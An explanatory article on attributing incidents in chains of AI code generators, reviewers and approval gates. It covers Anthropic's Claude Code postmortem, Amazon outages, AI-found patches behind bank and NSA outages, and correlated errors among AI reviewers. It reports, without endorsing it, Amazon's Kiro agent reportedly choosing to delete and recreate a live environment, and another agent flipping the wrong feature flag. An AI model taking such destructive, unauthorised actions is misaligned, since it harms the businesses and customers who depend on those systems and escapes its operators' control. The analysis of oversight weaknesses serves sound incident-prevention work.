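# Attributing incidents when failures pass through chains of AI generators and reviewers

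## What is a chain of AI generators and reviewers, and what does attributing a failure in it mean?

In a chain of AI generators and reviewers, one AI system produces something, other systems or people check it, and a rule or a person then lets it take effect. The product may be computer code, a text, a recommendation or a decision on an insurance claim. Each stage works on what the previous stage passed on. When a bad result gets through and does harm, several stages have usually had a chance to prevent it. Failure attribution means naming the stage, and the step within it, responsible for the failure. The right answer depends partly on why someone is asking.

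### A change to a shop's checkout

Software companies have documented their chains better than anyone else, and an invented example shows how one works. An online shop uses an outside company to process card payments. On busy evenings the payment company's system responds slowly, so the checkout page times out and the customer sees an error. An engineer asks an AI coding agent to make the checkout more tolerant of slow replies. The agent changes twelve lines in a shared file that the shop's software uses to contact every outside service. The software now resends any request that gets no reply within ten seconds.

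This is harmless for most requests, such as asking for a delivery price. But when the payment company replies late, it may already have charged the card, and a second request then charges it again. Programmers normally guard against this by attaching a unique identifier to each payment, so that the company can recognise and ignore a repeat. The agent's change doesn't include one, but it passes every check and goes live in the evening. By morning the shop has charged 340 customers twice, and some of them have overdrawn their accounts and owe their banks a fee.

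*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post about five weeks of review logs, lists an ordinary bug in which the software counted a refund twice after a payment timeout. Anthropic's model Claude had approved the change, and two other models each found the bug independently.

| Stage | What it receives | What it can stop | What happened at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator: the coding agent | The engineer's request and the existing code | Its own mistakes, before any other stage sees them | It wrote a retry that repeats payments |
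| Tests: programs that run the new code and compare the result with an expected one | The new code | Any wrong behaviour that a test covers | The agent's own test used a simulated payment company that never took the first payment, so no double charge appeared |
| Reviewers: two AI models, one looking for bugs and one for security holes | The changed lines and the agent's description of them | Any fault they recognise; an open objection blocks the change | Neither looked up which other code used the shared file, and neither objected |
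| Gate: a rule | The size and location of the change, the test results, the reviewers' verdicts | Any change that counts as risky under the rule, by sending it to a person | The change had fewer than 20 lines and lay outside the payments folder, so it needed no person |
| Deployment: release to customers, with monitoring afterwards | The approved code | Further harm, through a rollback (a return to the previous version) | An engineer rolled the change back in the morning, after complaints |

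A reviewer is any AI model or person that examines another stage's output and can object to it. The gate is the point where a rule or a person lets the output take effect. In many companies, a colleague still does this by clicking "approve".

Real chains have more layers. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), which Wang wrote with two colleagues at Anthropic, describes how a change to the company's coding tool is reviewed and released. Claude writes about 90% of the tool's code. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reads the change without seeing the first agent's work. Once the change becomes a pull request (a proposal to add it to the main code), the tests run on several platforms, and a failure blocks it. Several agents look for bugs in parallel while others vote on each finding, and a separate pass looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either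 the bug review or the security review also blocks the change. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. After approval, the checks run again on the latest version of the code. Anthropic's staff use the new version before the public does, and the release is gradual. Some parts of the code, including billing according to paddo, always need a person's approval. The shop's rule is cruder, since it depends on folders and line counts.

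### How widely companies use such chains

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, has published some of the most detailed figures. Its post *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that agents drive over 93% of the pull requests in its two main codebases, and that more than 19% are approved without a human reviewer. Fin's *2×*, a companion post from the company's technology chief in spring 2026, reports that the approval system evaluates roughly 60% of pull requests. Of the changes it approves, 86% are 20 lines or fewer. In the first four weeks, Claude wrote 497 changes that the system reviewed, approved and released.

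Intercom also argues that the arrangement is safer than human review, but the evidence for this is weaker. In a pilot of just over 100 automatic approvals, no changes were reverted (undone). The larger numbers, a revert rate of 0.53% for AI-written backend code against 5.39% for human-written code, compare code by who wrote it, so they do not isolate the effect of who approved it.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that had reviewed 535,290 changes written by AI, people or conventional scripts, and released 331,720 of them. An AI-generated change must satisfy fixed rules, such as touching no code subject to financial-reporting controls, and score low enough on a model that predicts the risk of an incident. An AI reviewer must also sort every part of the change into a safe category, with a confidence of at least 8 out of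 10. There is then a delay before release, during which a person can still reject the change. Changes that went through RADAR caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, but much of that gap was to be expected because RADAR is designed to select low-risk changes.

The practice is spreading beyond a few large firms. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine learning library, now lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from its own maintainers. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, published when Anthropic launched its AI reviewer, described approval as a human decision, but by October 2026 the classifier in Wang's account could waive human approval. On the generating side, Greptile's *Lessons Learned About Coding Agents from Millions of AI-Generated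 PR's* reports that the share of pull requests that detectably came from agents rose from under 1% in February 2025 to 27.6% in April 2026 across 65,000 organisations. Greptile sells AI code review, so it has an interest in the number.

People are still part of the chain, though. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, run by the publication LeadDev and sponsored by another review vendor, CodeRabbit. 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote, while 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged into the main code. It is unclear how much that manual review can stop, since 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check whether it runs and passes its tests.

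Insurance claims pass through similar chains. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows a claim for AUD 250 of food that spoiled in a power cut in Adelaide. A planning agent starts the work, monitored by a security agent. Other agents confirm that the policy covers spoiled food, that there was a storm and that nothing suggests fraud, and calculate the payment. An audit agent then reviews the process and writes a summary, and a human employee decides whether to pay. In the terms used for the shop, the agents that establish cover, weather, fraud and amount are generators, the audit agent is a reviewer and the employee is the gate. An employee who relies on the summary depends on the audit agent to notice a wrong weather finding. Allianz processes some other claims without an employee, and its *For People. For Pets. For Trust* states that fully automated processing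 accounted for 49.7% of the company's German pet insurance claims in 2025.

### Escapes, incidents and the records they leave

An incident is an event in which a system in use does harm, or fails badly enough that someone has to respond. An escape is an error that passes every reviewer and gate and takes effect. The double charges at the shop were both an incident and an escape, but either can occur without the other. Most of Intercom's largest outages came from infrastructure faults, unexpected patterns of customer use and failures at other companies, rather than from changes to product code, so code review had no chance to catch them. Conversely, Adams and colleagues point out that engineers may fix a fault in released code that never became a production incident. Few organisations count their escapes. In the survey that Kerner reports, 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks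 defects that reach production, while 30% said theirs tracks how many tokens (the units in which AI companies meter use) its AI tools consume.

An error in a chain can also be an action an agent takes, even when its code is correct. *Stop trying to review AI's code faster* (Rousseau, 2026) describes an AI agent that was helping the incident-management company Rootly move its feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a product on and off, from one system to another. The code was correct and the tests passed, so a reviewer who saw only the code had nothing to object to. The agent then flipped the wrong flag in the wrong system, and a feature stayed broken for hours in staging, the rehearsal copy of the product.

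After an incident, many organisations conduct a postmortem, an investigation meant to prevent a repetition. It usually centres on a root cause analysis, which looks for the conditions whose removal would have prevented the incident. There is rarely just one, despite the singular name. At the shop, these conditions included the missing identifier, the simulated payment company that made the test useless, and the rule that let a change to a shared file bypass people. Each is a contributing factor, one of several conditions that together produced the incident. Deciding whether any of them counts as *the* cause is harder and requires a definition of cause.

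Investigators work from the trace, the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs, tool calls (the actions an agent takes through other software) and approvals in one run of the chain. Intercom keeps the review comments, approval decision, test results and merge event for every AI-approved change, partly because its auditors want the same evidence no matter who approved it. A good trace from the shop would contain the engineer's request, the twelve lines, both reviewers' verdicts that they found no problems, and the reason the rule waived human review. It would also show that neither reviewer had looked at the checkout code, because no tool call opened it.

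Many traces are worse than that because agents commonly act under the account of the person running them. Rousseau complains that the audit log then shows that the human did it. His company sells tools for managing incidents, but the problem is easy to reproduce. If the shop's agent and engineer share a login, nobody can tell from the log which of them edited the file. Volume also makes attribution harder. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, and Adams and colleagues concede that an incident can be matched to the wrong change when several take effect close together.

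### Why the purpose changes the answer

People ask which stage failed because they want to prevent a repeat, find the component that needs repair, or decide who compensates the victim. The right answer can depend on the purpose, as the shop's double charges show.

Repair is the most urgent reason to attribute a failure. The engineer who has to get checkout working again needs to find the defective part, which is the retry code, and that points to the generator. If the agent writes the same unsafe retry whenever it receives a similar request, its instructions need correcting as well as its output. Some companies act on this kind of attribution automatically. At Meta, changes written under a set of standing instructions for the code-writing agent can be released through RADAR only if that set has caused no production incident in the previous 60 days, and engineers can block the set permanently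 after an incident. An investigator who blames the wrong change there may take a sound set of instructions out of service and leave the faulty one in use.

The twelve lines are less useful for preventing a repeat, because the next escape will probably have nothing to do with retries. It is more useful to know that a small edit to a shared file can alter every payment without a person seeing it, which points to the gate. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that changes to payment logic should be judged by how they could fail and how far the damage could spread, and should go to an engineer who owns that area. The shop's rule had the same aim but failed because it relied on folder names, which are a poor guide to what a change affects.

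Lessons other than the gate are also defensible. Intercom's review agent traces how a change affects the rest of the code, and in testing it flagged a one-line edit to on-screen text that contradicted a validation rule elsewhere. Reviewers working that way might well have caught the repeated payments, so the shop could decide to improve its reviewers and leave the gate as it is. Rousseau thinks faster review does not catch the errors that matter most, and would put the effort into deployment, with automatic alarms and rollback. An alarm comparing the number of charges with the number of orders would have stopped the damage within minutes instead of letting it continue all night. Each of these measures addresses a real contributing factor, and the choice among them depends on what each costs and how many other errors it would stop.

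The customer with an overdraft fee can seek compensation without this analysis. Compensation has to come from a person or a company, so a stage matters here only because someone is responsible for it. The customer dealt with the shop, which put the code into service and charged them twice. The natural place to start is therefore deployment and the company that controls it, even if the postmortem finds that the agent wrote the error and the gate's rule let it through. In legal terms, the shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use, and the company that built the coding agent is its developer. Whether the shop can recover part of its loss from the developer depends on their contract and on liability law, and finding which component needs repair does not settle it.

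Public arguments about AI failures often conflate these purposes. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that an internal Amazon document at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, while the company publicly blamed the one incident that involved AI on user error that its systems had allowed to spread. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because an AI-assisted change can contribute to an outage for which a company holds an employee responsible.

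The LeadDev survey shows similar ambiguity. Asked who is accountable when one AI agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% of respondents named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it. At the shop, a rule approved the change instead of a person, so the first answer would make the engineer who asked for a more patient checkout accountable. Intercom similarly requires whoever ships a change to watch it go live, be ready to roll it back and answer for the outcome. That is a sensible way to make sure somebody is available when complaints arrive, but it does not help the shop decide whether to keep a gate that measures risk by folder.

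## What have published investigations of such failures found?

Few organisations publish enough about a failure for an outsider to trace it through each stage. Anthropic published such an account on 23 April 2026, after users had complained for weeks that Claude Code, its coding agent, was getting worse. Two failures at Amazon, and a run of outages at American banks and the National Security Agency (NSA), left a thinner public record of company statements, press reports and testimony. People disagree about what caused these failures even where they agree on most of the events.

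### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the company's models. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected.

| Change | In force | Purpose | Checks before release | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort (how long the model works before it answers) | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Internal tests, which showed slightly weaker results and much shorter waits | Users preferred better answers to faster ones |
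| Clearing old reasoning from sessions left idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper restarts | Human and automated code review, several kinds of test, use by staff | The software cleared the reasoning at every later turn, not just once |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Fewer words from a talkative new model | Several weeks of internal testing | Coding quality fell |

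Anthropic changed the default effort setting deliberately and knew some of the downsides in advance. It told users about the change inside the product and later added reminders and a selector, but most users kept the new default. Anthropic now calls the decision the wrong trade-off. A code reviewer would have had nothing to catch, because the software worked as intended.

The caching bug, by contrast, was an escape in the full sense. When a user sends Claude Code a message, the software also sends the earlier conversation, including the model's reasoning about its previous edits. Anthropic caches a processed copy of this material so that the next request needs less processing, and discards the copy after a period of inactivity. When a user returns after an hour, the whole conversation therefore has to be processed again. Engineers wanted to reduce that processing by dropping the old reasoning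 once, when the user returned, but the new code kept dropping it for the rest of the session. Claude went on editing files and running commands without the record of why it had begun, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices. The shortened conversation also no longer matched the cached copy, so each request needed more processing. Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast.

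The faulty change got past multiple human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of code), end-to-end tests (which check the whole product), automated verification and daily use by Anthropic's staff. They missed the bug partly because it appeared only in sessions left idle. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One involved message queuing and ran only inside the company. The other changed how the tool displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the versions meant for the public. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

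The timing of the changes made attribution even harder. Each change reached different users on a different schedule, so the complaints looked like a vague, general decline, which neither staff use nor internal tests reproduced at first. The lower effort setting and the caching bug also overlapped for twelve days. After Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April, the bug kept causing sessions to lose earlier context for three more days. Anyone who judged the restored setting by whether complaints stopped would have wrongly concluded that the lower setting had done no harm.

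During the investigation, Anthropic ran its AI reviewer again on the pull requests that had introduced the bug. Opus 4.7, a newer version of Claude, found the bug when given the other code repositories needed for complete context. Opus 4.6 did not find it. The result suggests that an AI reviewer could have stopped the error, but it concerns a single bug, and the people running the test already knew which changes were at fault. Anthropic gives no result for Opus 4.7 without the extra repositories and does not make clear whether Opus 4.6 had them, so the effects of the model and the context cannot be separated. It also does not report how often Opus 4.7, given the extra repositories, raises false alarms on sound code, which matters when deciding whether its objections should block a change. Opus 4.7 was released to the public on 16 April, three weeks after the bug reached users.

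Anthropic concluded that its reviewers needed to see more code, and began adding support for extra repositories. That is plausible, because reviewers that lack the same piece of context are likely to miss the same error. The postmortem says much less about the generator, and does not identify who or what wrote the faulty change. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) reports that Claude Code generated around 80% of Anthropic's code at the time, so Claude may well have written the change. Yet the only remedy aimed at the generator is guidance, added to Claude's standing instructions, about changes meant for one particular model.

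Orosz also describes an Anthropic bug that occurred on every visit to Claude's website. In March 2026, the text box lost the first words of a message if a paying customer began typing before the page had finished loading. Anthropic fixed it within three days of Orosz's complaint spreading on social media. Orosz assumes that AI wrote much of the site but does not show that it wrote this part. Still, the case suggests that the company's checks could miss common faults as well as obscure ones.

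The instruction to keep answers short exposed a different gap, the narrow coverage of Anthropic's pre-release evaluations. The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. The pre-release evaluations showed no loss of quality. Engineers later used a broader set of evaluations to measure the effect of removing lines from the model's instructions, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to these instructions.

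Anthropic was the developer, deployer and investigator in this case, and its own account is the only source outsiders have for most of the details. Still, it published dates, explained the mechanisms and named the checks that failed, including several details that reflect badly on it. Amazon has released far less about the failures described next.

### A deleted environment at Amazon Web Services

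In mid-December 2025, an interruption affected Cost Explorer, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that it lasted 13 hours. According to the technology news site GeekWire, the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

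Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) that was broader than it should have been. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon did not deny that AI was involved, but told the Financial Times that the AI's involvement was a coincidence. In the rebuttal, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro chose to delete the environment, and it did not give the length of what it called a brief interruption.

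Two controls should have protected the live system from the agent. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as saying that Kiro, by default, asks for authorisation before taking any action. The employee's role should also have limited what the agent could access, but this employee had broader permissions than expected. Amazon concluded that the problem was access control, not AI autonomy.

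The wide role explains why the deletion was possible, but not what happened to the request for authorisation. Someone may have approved the deletion without understanding it, or may have allowed Kiro to proceed without asking. The newspaper's sources suggest the second. A trace of the session would probably settle this, and would also show whether Kiro described the deletion accurately to the person in charge. This matters for attribution because a person who approves a clearly described deletion makes a different mistake from one who never sees it.

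Amazon's main argument is that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or with manual action. The permission would have let an engineer delete the environment by hand, but that does not mean an engineer would have done so. Amazon's account and that of the Financial Times' sources can both be accurate, because the failure required the access that Amazon's statement addresses as well as the agent's choice of repair that the sources described.

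Orosz largely takes Amazon's side on responsibility. He argues that an engineer who lets an agent run without guardrails is responsible for the result, just as a programmer who crashes a server by deleting two lines cannot blame the text editor. The comparison is weak because a text editor does not decide which lines to delete. Orosz partly accepts this, noting that agents can cause damage that engineers do not expect until they have seen it happen, and that companies such as Amazon press their staff to use agents as much as possible. Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro, according to Engadget.

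Amazon's rebuttal deserves a careful reading because, as GeekWire points out, the company sells agentic tools to AWS customers, which makes any story about outages caused by AI especially unwelcome. Amazon does sometimes blame software, and it attributed a more serious 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 to a bug in its automation software. It called the Financial Times' claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that this event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon, so the denial was about which division had the incident.

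### Advice from an outdated wiki

In March 2026 the Financial Times, quoted at length by Orosz, reported on a briefing note for a meeting of engineers in Amazon's retail business, which had suffered several outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, some of whose features were widespread damage and changes made with the help of generative AI. The contributing factors it listed included new uses of generative AI for which the company had not fully established safeguards. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, added that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes.

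Amazon again objected publicly, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described this as a user error that its systems had allowed to spread, and said the incident's cause was unrelated to AI.

Amazon's description makes that last claim hard to accept in full. An AI tool inferred advice from a wiki page that nobody had updated, the engineer was the only known reviewer of that advice, and weak limits inside the retail systems let the error spread. An engineer who read the page directly might have made the same mistake, which partly supports Amazon. But a person who opens a wiki page can often see when it was last edited, and advice inferred from the page may leave out the date. Amazon does not report whether the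 tool cited its source, whether anyone reviewed the engineer's action or which tests it passed.

The phrase "AI-written code" also excludes failures like the retail incident, in which the tool produced advice and the engineer took the action. A company that counts only incidents caused by AI-written code would record none here, while one that counts AI-assisted changes could record one. The briefing note and the rebuttal also seem to cover different periods. The note, as the Financial Times reported it, referred to a trend over recent months, while Amazon was describing a few outages in a single week. One AI-related incident in that week is compatible with several over the longer period.

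The two sides contradict each other more directly on the approval rule. Orosz, relying on the Financial Times, presented senior sign-off as a new requirement. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false, and that the newspaper has corrected some of its assertions. The quoted sentence is consistent with Treadwell either restating an existing practice or proposing one that Amazon did not adopt, so the rule is poor evidence of what Amazon's managers thought had caused the outages.

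### Hurried patches at banks and the NSA

In the November 2026 outages, AI seems to have entered the chain much earlier, by finding security flaws. An AI model examines an organisation's software and reports weaknesses. Someone then writes a patch (an update that fixes the weakness), engineers test it, a manager approves it and the organisation installs it. The patch can cause an outage even if the AI model's report was correct.

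The patching workload had grown quickly. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal figures showing that Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. CNBC reported in October that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 internal staff, to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

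On Monday 16 November, a problem at JPMorgan Chase caused trouble with online accounts and the money transfer service Zelle for customers of several large American banks. A Chase spokesman blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system" and said that the issue was Chase's alone (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). He did not mention patches or AI. The next day, the NSA acknowledged that some internal systems had suffered "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". A defense official told the Associated Press that the problem had disrupted NSANet, the agency's classified internal network (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*).

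Within a day, several people were linking these failures to AI. According to three unnamed people who spoke to the Washington Sun, Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI temporarily overwhelmed their systems. Stanciuc, who relayed the story, said her publication had not verified it. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked botched patches to the NSA and banking outages, this time on the record.

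Administration officials described the incidents in more general terms. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified on 18 November that they were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that the events had different causes but acknowledged that patching sometimes disrupts systems briefly. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, blamed "new technology" that organisations had placed on top of very old computer systems. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Mullin's remark, but its headline is much blunter than its evidence. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the causes remained unclear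 but that patching was likely a major factor.

The evidence about the NSA outage has since become firmer. *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton linked the outage to efforts to patch PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Multiple sources gave the same explanation in CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. This is consistent with the agency's original statement, since patching is a form of maintenance, but the word "routine" did not indicate that the work was meant to close security flaws.

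The strongest statement about the banks came on 24 November, when Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, attributed recent banking glitches to real-time patching for AI cybersecurity (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Moynihan has better access to the facts than the outside experts journalists quoted, but he runs a different bank from the one where the trouble of 16 November began. Bussewitz and Sweet reported that Bank of America's own services were working that day. A hurried patch may have introduced JPMorgan Chase's bug, and the wording of the bank's spokesman does not rule this out, but the bank has not publicly made the connection in the accounts described here.

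It is even harder to say which check failed. Yuval Itzchakov, technology chief of a security company, told The Straits Times that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without a full test cycle. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, said the weakness was in approval, because the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems that the patch touches. He called this a failure of implementation. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance disagreed, telling Forlini that the disruption is part of a necessary phase of repair, much as a transport department has to stop traffic to mend a cracked bridge. All three were describing the industry in general, and none reported having examined a failed patch at the NSA or JPMorgan Chase.

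Even on the account least favourable to AI, the models found real flaws. The outages would then have resulted partly from the number of accurate findings and the fear that attackers with similar tools would find the same flaws. That would not be an AI error, although the outages might not have happened without the AI. These accounts omit some facts that would make the attribution more precise. Forlini asks whether the tools overstated the importance of the flaws, and whether they recommended changes in bulk that a person then approved without proper checks. If a tool labelled minor flaws as urgent, it is partly responsible for the failure in a way that an accurate tool is not.

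### Microsoft's outage of 12 November

News reports often listed Microsoft's outage alongside the other failures that week, but published accounts of Microsoft's investigation do not attribute any part of it to AI. The company traced the outage, which affected Outlook, Teams and other services in 74 countries, to a July update for the servers that direct network traffic. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes the preliminary report, which found that under heavy load the update made parts of a Windows process compete for the same resource, exhausting the server's processor and memory. The update had passed load tests and run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, but the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores.

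Two operating conditions then coincided with the defect. Microsoft Teams shifted its traffic to servers that also carried email, which raised the load, and an unrelated problem from the day before had taken nearly 14% of those servers' capacity out of service. As each server stopped responding, its traffic moved to a healthy one, which then failed in the same way. The outage peaked within two hours, when over 80% of the servers had stopped responding. According to *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026), Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who published a summary, counted the defect as one of "three main factors".

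This case closely resembles the Claude Code bug. In both, a change passed its tests because the test conditions differed from those of some real use, and an unrelated circumstance affected whether anyone saw the fault. This is an old problem in software and can occur without AI. An investigator who finds an AI system in a chain should therefore ask whether the tests would have missed the same fault in human work.

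Microsoft's account also shows that older defects can be harder to reverse. Companies usually contain a bad release by rolling it back, but the faulty update was several months old, and Lamanna explained that the normal rollback tools could not undo it quickly. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour. Many automated approval systems depend on monitoring a release for a few hours or days, which would not have revealed a latent defect like this one.

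### How the description selects the remedy

Amazon could have responded to the December failure in several ways, depending on the cause. If an engineer was careless, training would be a natural response. If Kiro made a bad choice, Amazon should change the agent, for example by requiring separate confirmation before it can delete an environment. If the role had excessive permissions, Amazon should tighten access for people and agents alike. Amazon's headline description was "user error", but the one safeguard it named, mandatory peer review for access to the live system, mainly addresses access control. This is sensible because a second person may stop a dangerous action no matter who or what proposed it. It does less to stop an agent with appropriate permissions from choosing a destructive repair.

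The measure also protects only Amazon. Other companies pay to use Kiro and set their own permissions. Calling the failure "user error" implies that each of them should check its configuration, whereas "AI error" would imply a change to the product they all use. The description therefore affects who has to prevent similar failures.

After the retail incident, Amazon updated its internal guidance, a natural response if the account of the incident begins with an outdated wiki. Describing the incident as an "AI-assisted change" leads instead to requiring senior sign-off, a rule Amazon denies introducing. Sign-off might not have helped, because the engineer would first have had to recognise that acting on a tool's advice counted as an AI-assisted change, and the senior colleague would have had to know that the wiki was out of date. Amazon also said that its systems let the error spread too far,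 which suggests a third measure, limiting how much one mistaken action can affect. Such a limit would work even if nobody noticed that the advice was bad, and it would cover mistakes unrelated to AI.

The explanations for the November outages suggest a wider range of remedies, some of which conflict. If hurried patching was the cause, organisations should test for longer and install fewer patches at once, but that leaves known flaws open to attackers for longer. Mullin's emphasis on old systems would favour replacing them, which takes years. Shah's account would favour showing the approver which systems a patch touches. Steinhauer's implies accepting some disruption until the number of flaws falls. A narrower option is to patch the vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited first, which could leave time to test many of the other patches fully. Attackers were known to have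 exploited 1,363 of the roughly 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, according to Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck, quoted in The Straits Times. But AI tools also help attackers to exploit new flaws quickly, so the list of urgent ones may be out of date by the time a bank acts on it. The NSA's first description, "routine maintenance", supports none of these measures, because it gives no reason to change the way of working.

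Anthropic matched several remedies to several conditions instead of choosing a single description, so each remedy can be checked against the bug it is meant to prevent. Its plan to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code looks weaker when checked this way. This would have removed the effect of the internal message-queuing experiment, but the change to how reasoning is displayed suppressed the caching bug in public versions too, so staff would still have missed it in most command-line sessions. Giving the AI reviewer more context is the only remedy for that bug that Anthropic reports having tried on the faulty code itself.

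## Why do several automated checks miss the same error?

A second reviewer is useful only if it catches errors that the first one missed. When a change passes through two reviewers, the probability of an escape is:

P(escape) = P(defect) × P(first reviewer misses | defect) × P(second reviewer misses | defect, first missed)

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor describes the generator and the second describes the first reviewer. The third depends on both reviewers, and equals the second reviewer's ordinary miss rate only if the two reviewers' misses are independent.

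Two systems have correlated errors when they make errors on the same cases more often than independent systems would. Suppose coding agents write 50 changes that each contain a defect, and two automated reviewers each miss 20% of defects. The first reviewer misses 10. If the reviewers' misses are independent, the second misses 20% of those 10, so 2 defects get past both reviewers. If the second misses 70% of those 10, 7 get past both. The second reviewer can be equally capable in both cases, missing 10 of the 50 defects overall, but in the second case 7 of its 10 misses are defects that the first reviewer also missed.

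Reviewers' misses can be correlated even when the reviewers have nothing in common. Suppose 40 of the 50 defects are easy and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other 10 are hard and each reviewer misses 80%. Each reviewer misses 2 easy defects and 8 hard ones on average, which is still 20% overall. Even if the reviewers' misses on any given defect are independent, both reviewers miss an average of 6.5 defects, nearly all of them hard. So if both miss the same seven defects, that doesn't prove they share a flaw. An investigator also has to ask what made those defects hard.

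### Models that make the same mistakes

The largest measurements of correlated errors use multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to tell which answers are wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

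Pairs of models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. But accurate models from different companies also had highly correlated errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

These percentages leave out the questions that only one model got wrong, so they are not the third factor in the formula. They matter most for a reviewer that checks an answer by working out its own, because it accepts a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges in this way, each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

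Two accurate models will agree often even if they are unrelated, so a fair measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A standard measure, error consistency, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

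If the two models actually agree on 91% of questions, their score is 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model assigns to each option.

The researchers then had nine models grade, without an answer key, free-text answers from 39 models. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Some of this reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after they controlled for accuracy.

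Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, using a reviewer from another company gives less protection than it used to. But both studies used exam questions and models from 2025 or earlier, so they are only indirect evidence about today's code reviewers.

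### Models that review code

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides the numbers needed to calculate the third factor. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. In a fresh session, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and missed 94. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed 65 of those 94, or 69%, compared with 57% of all 150. If the two models' misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 errors instead of 65.

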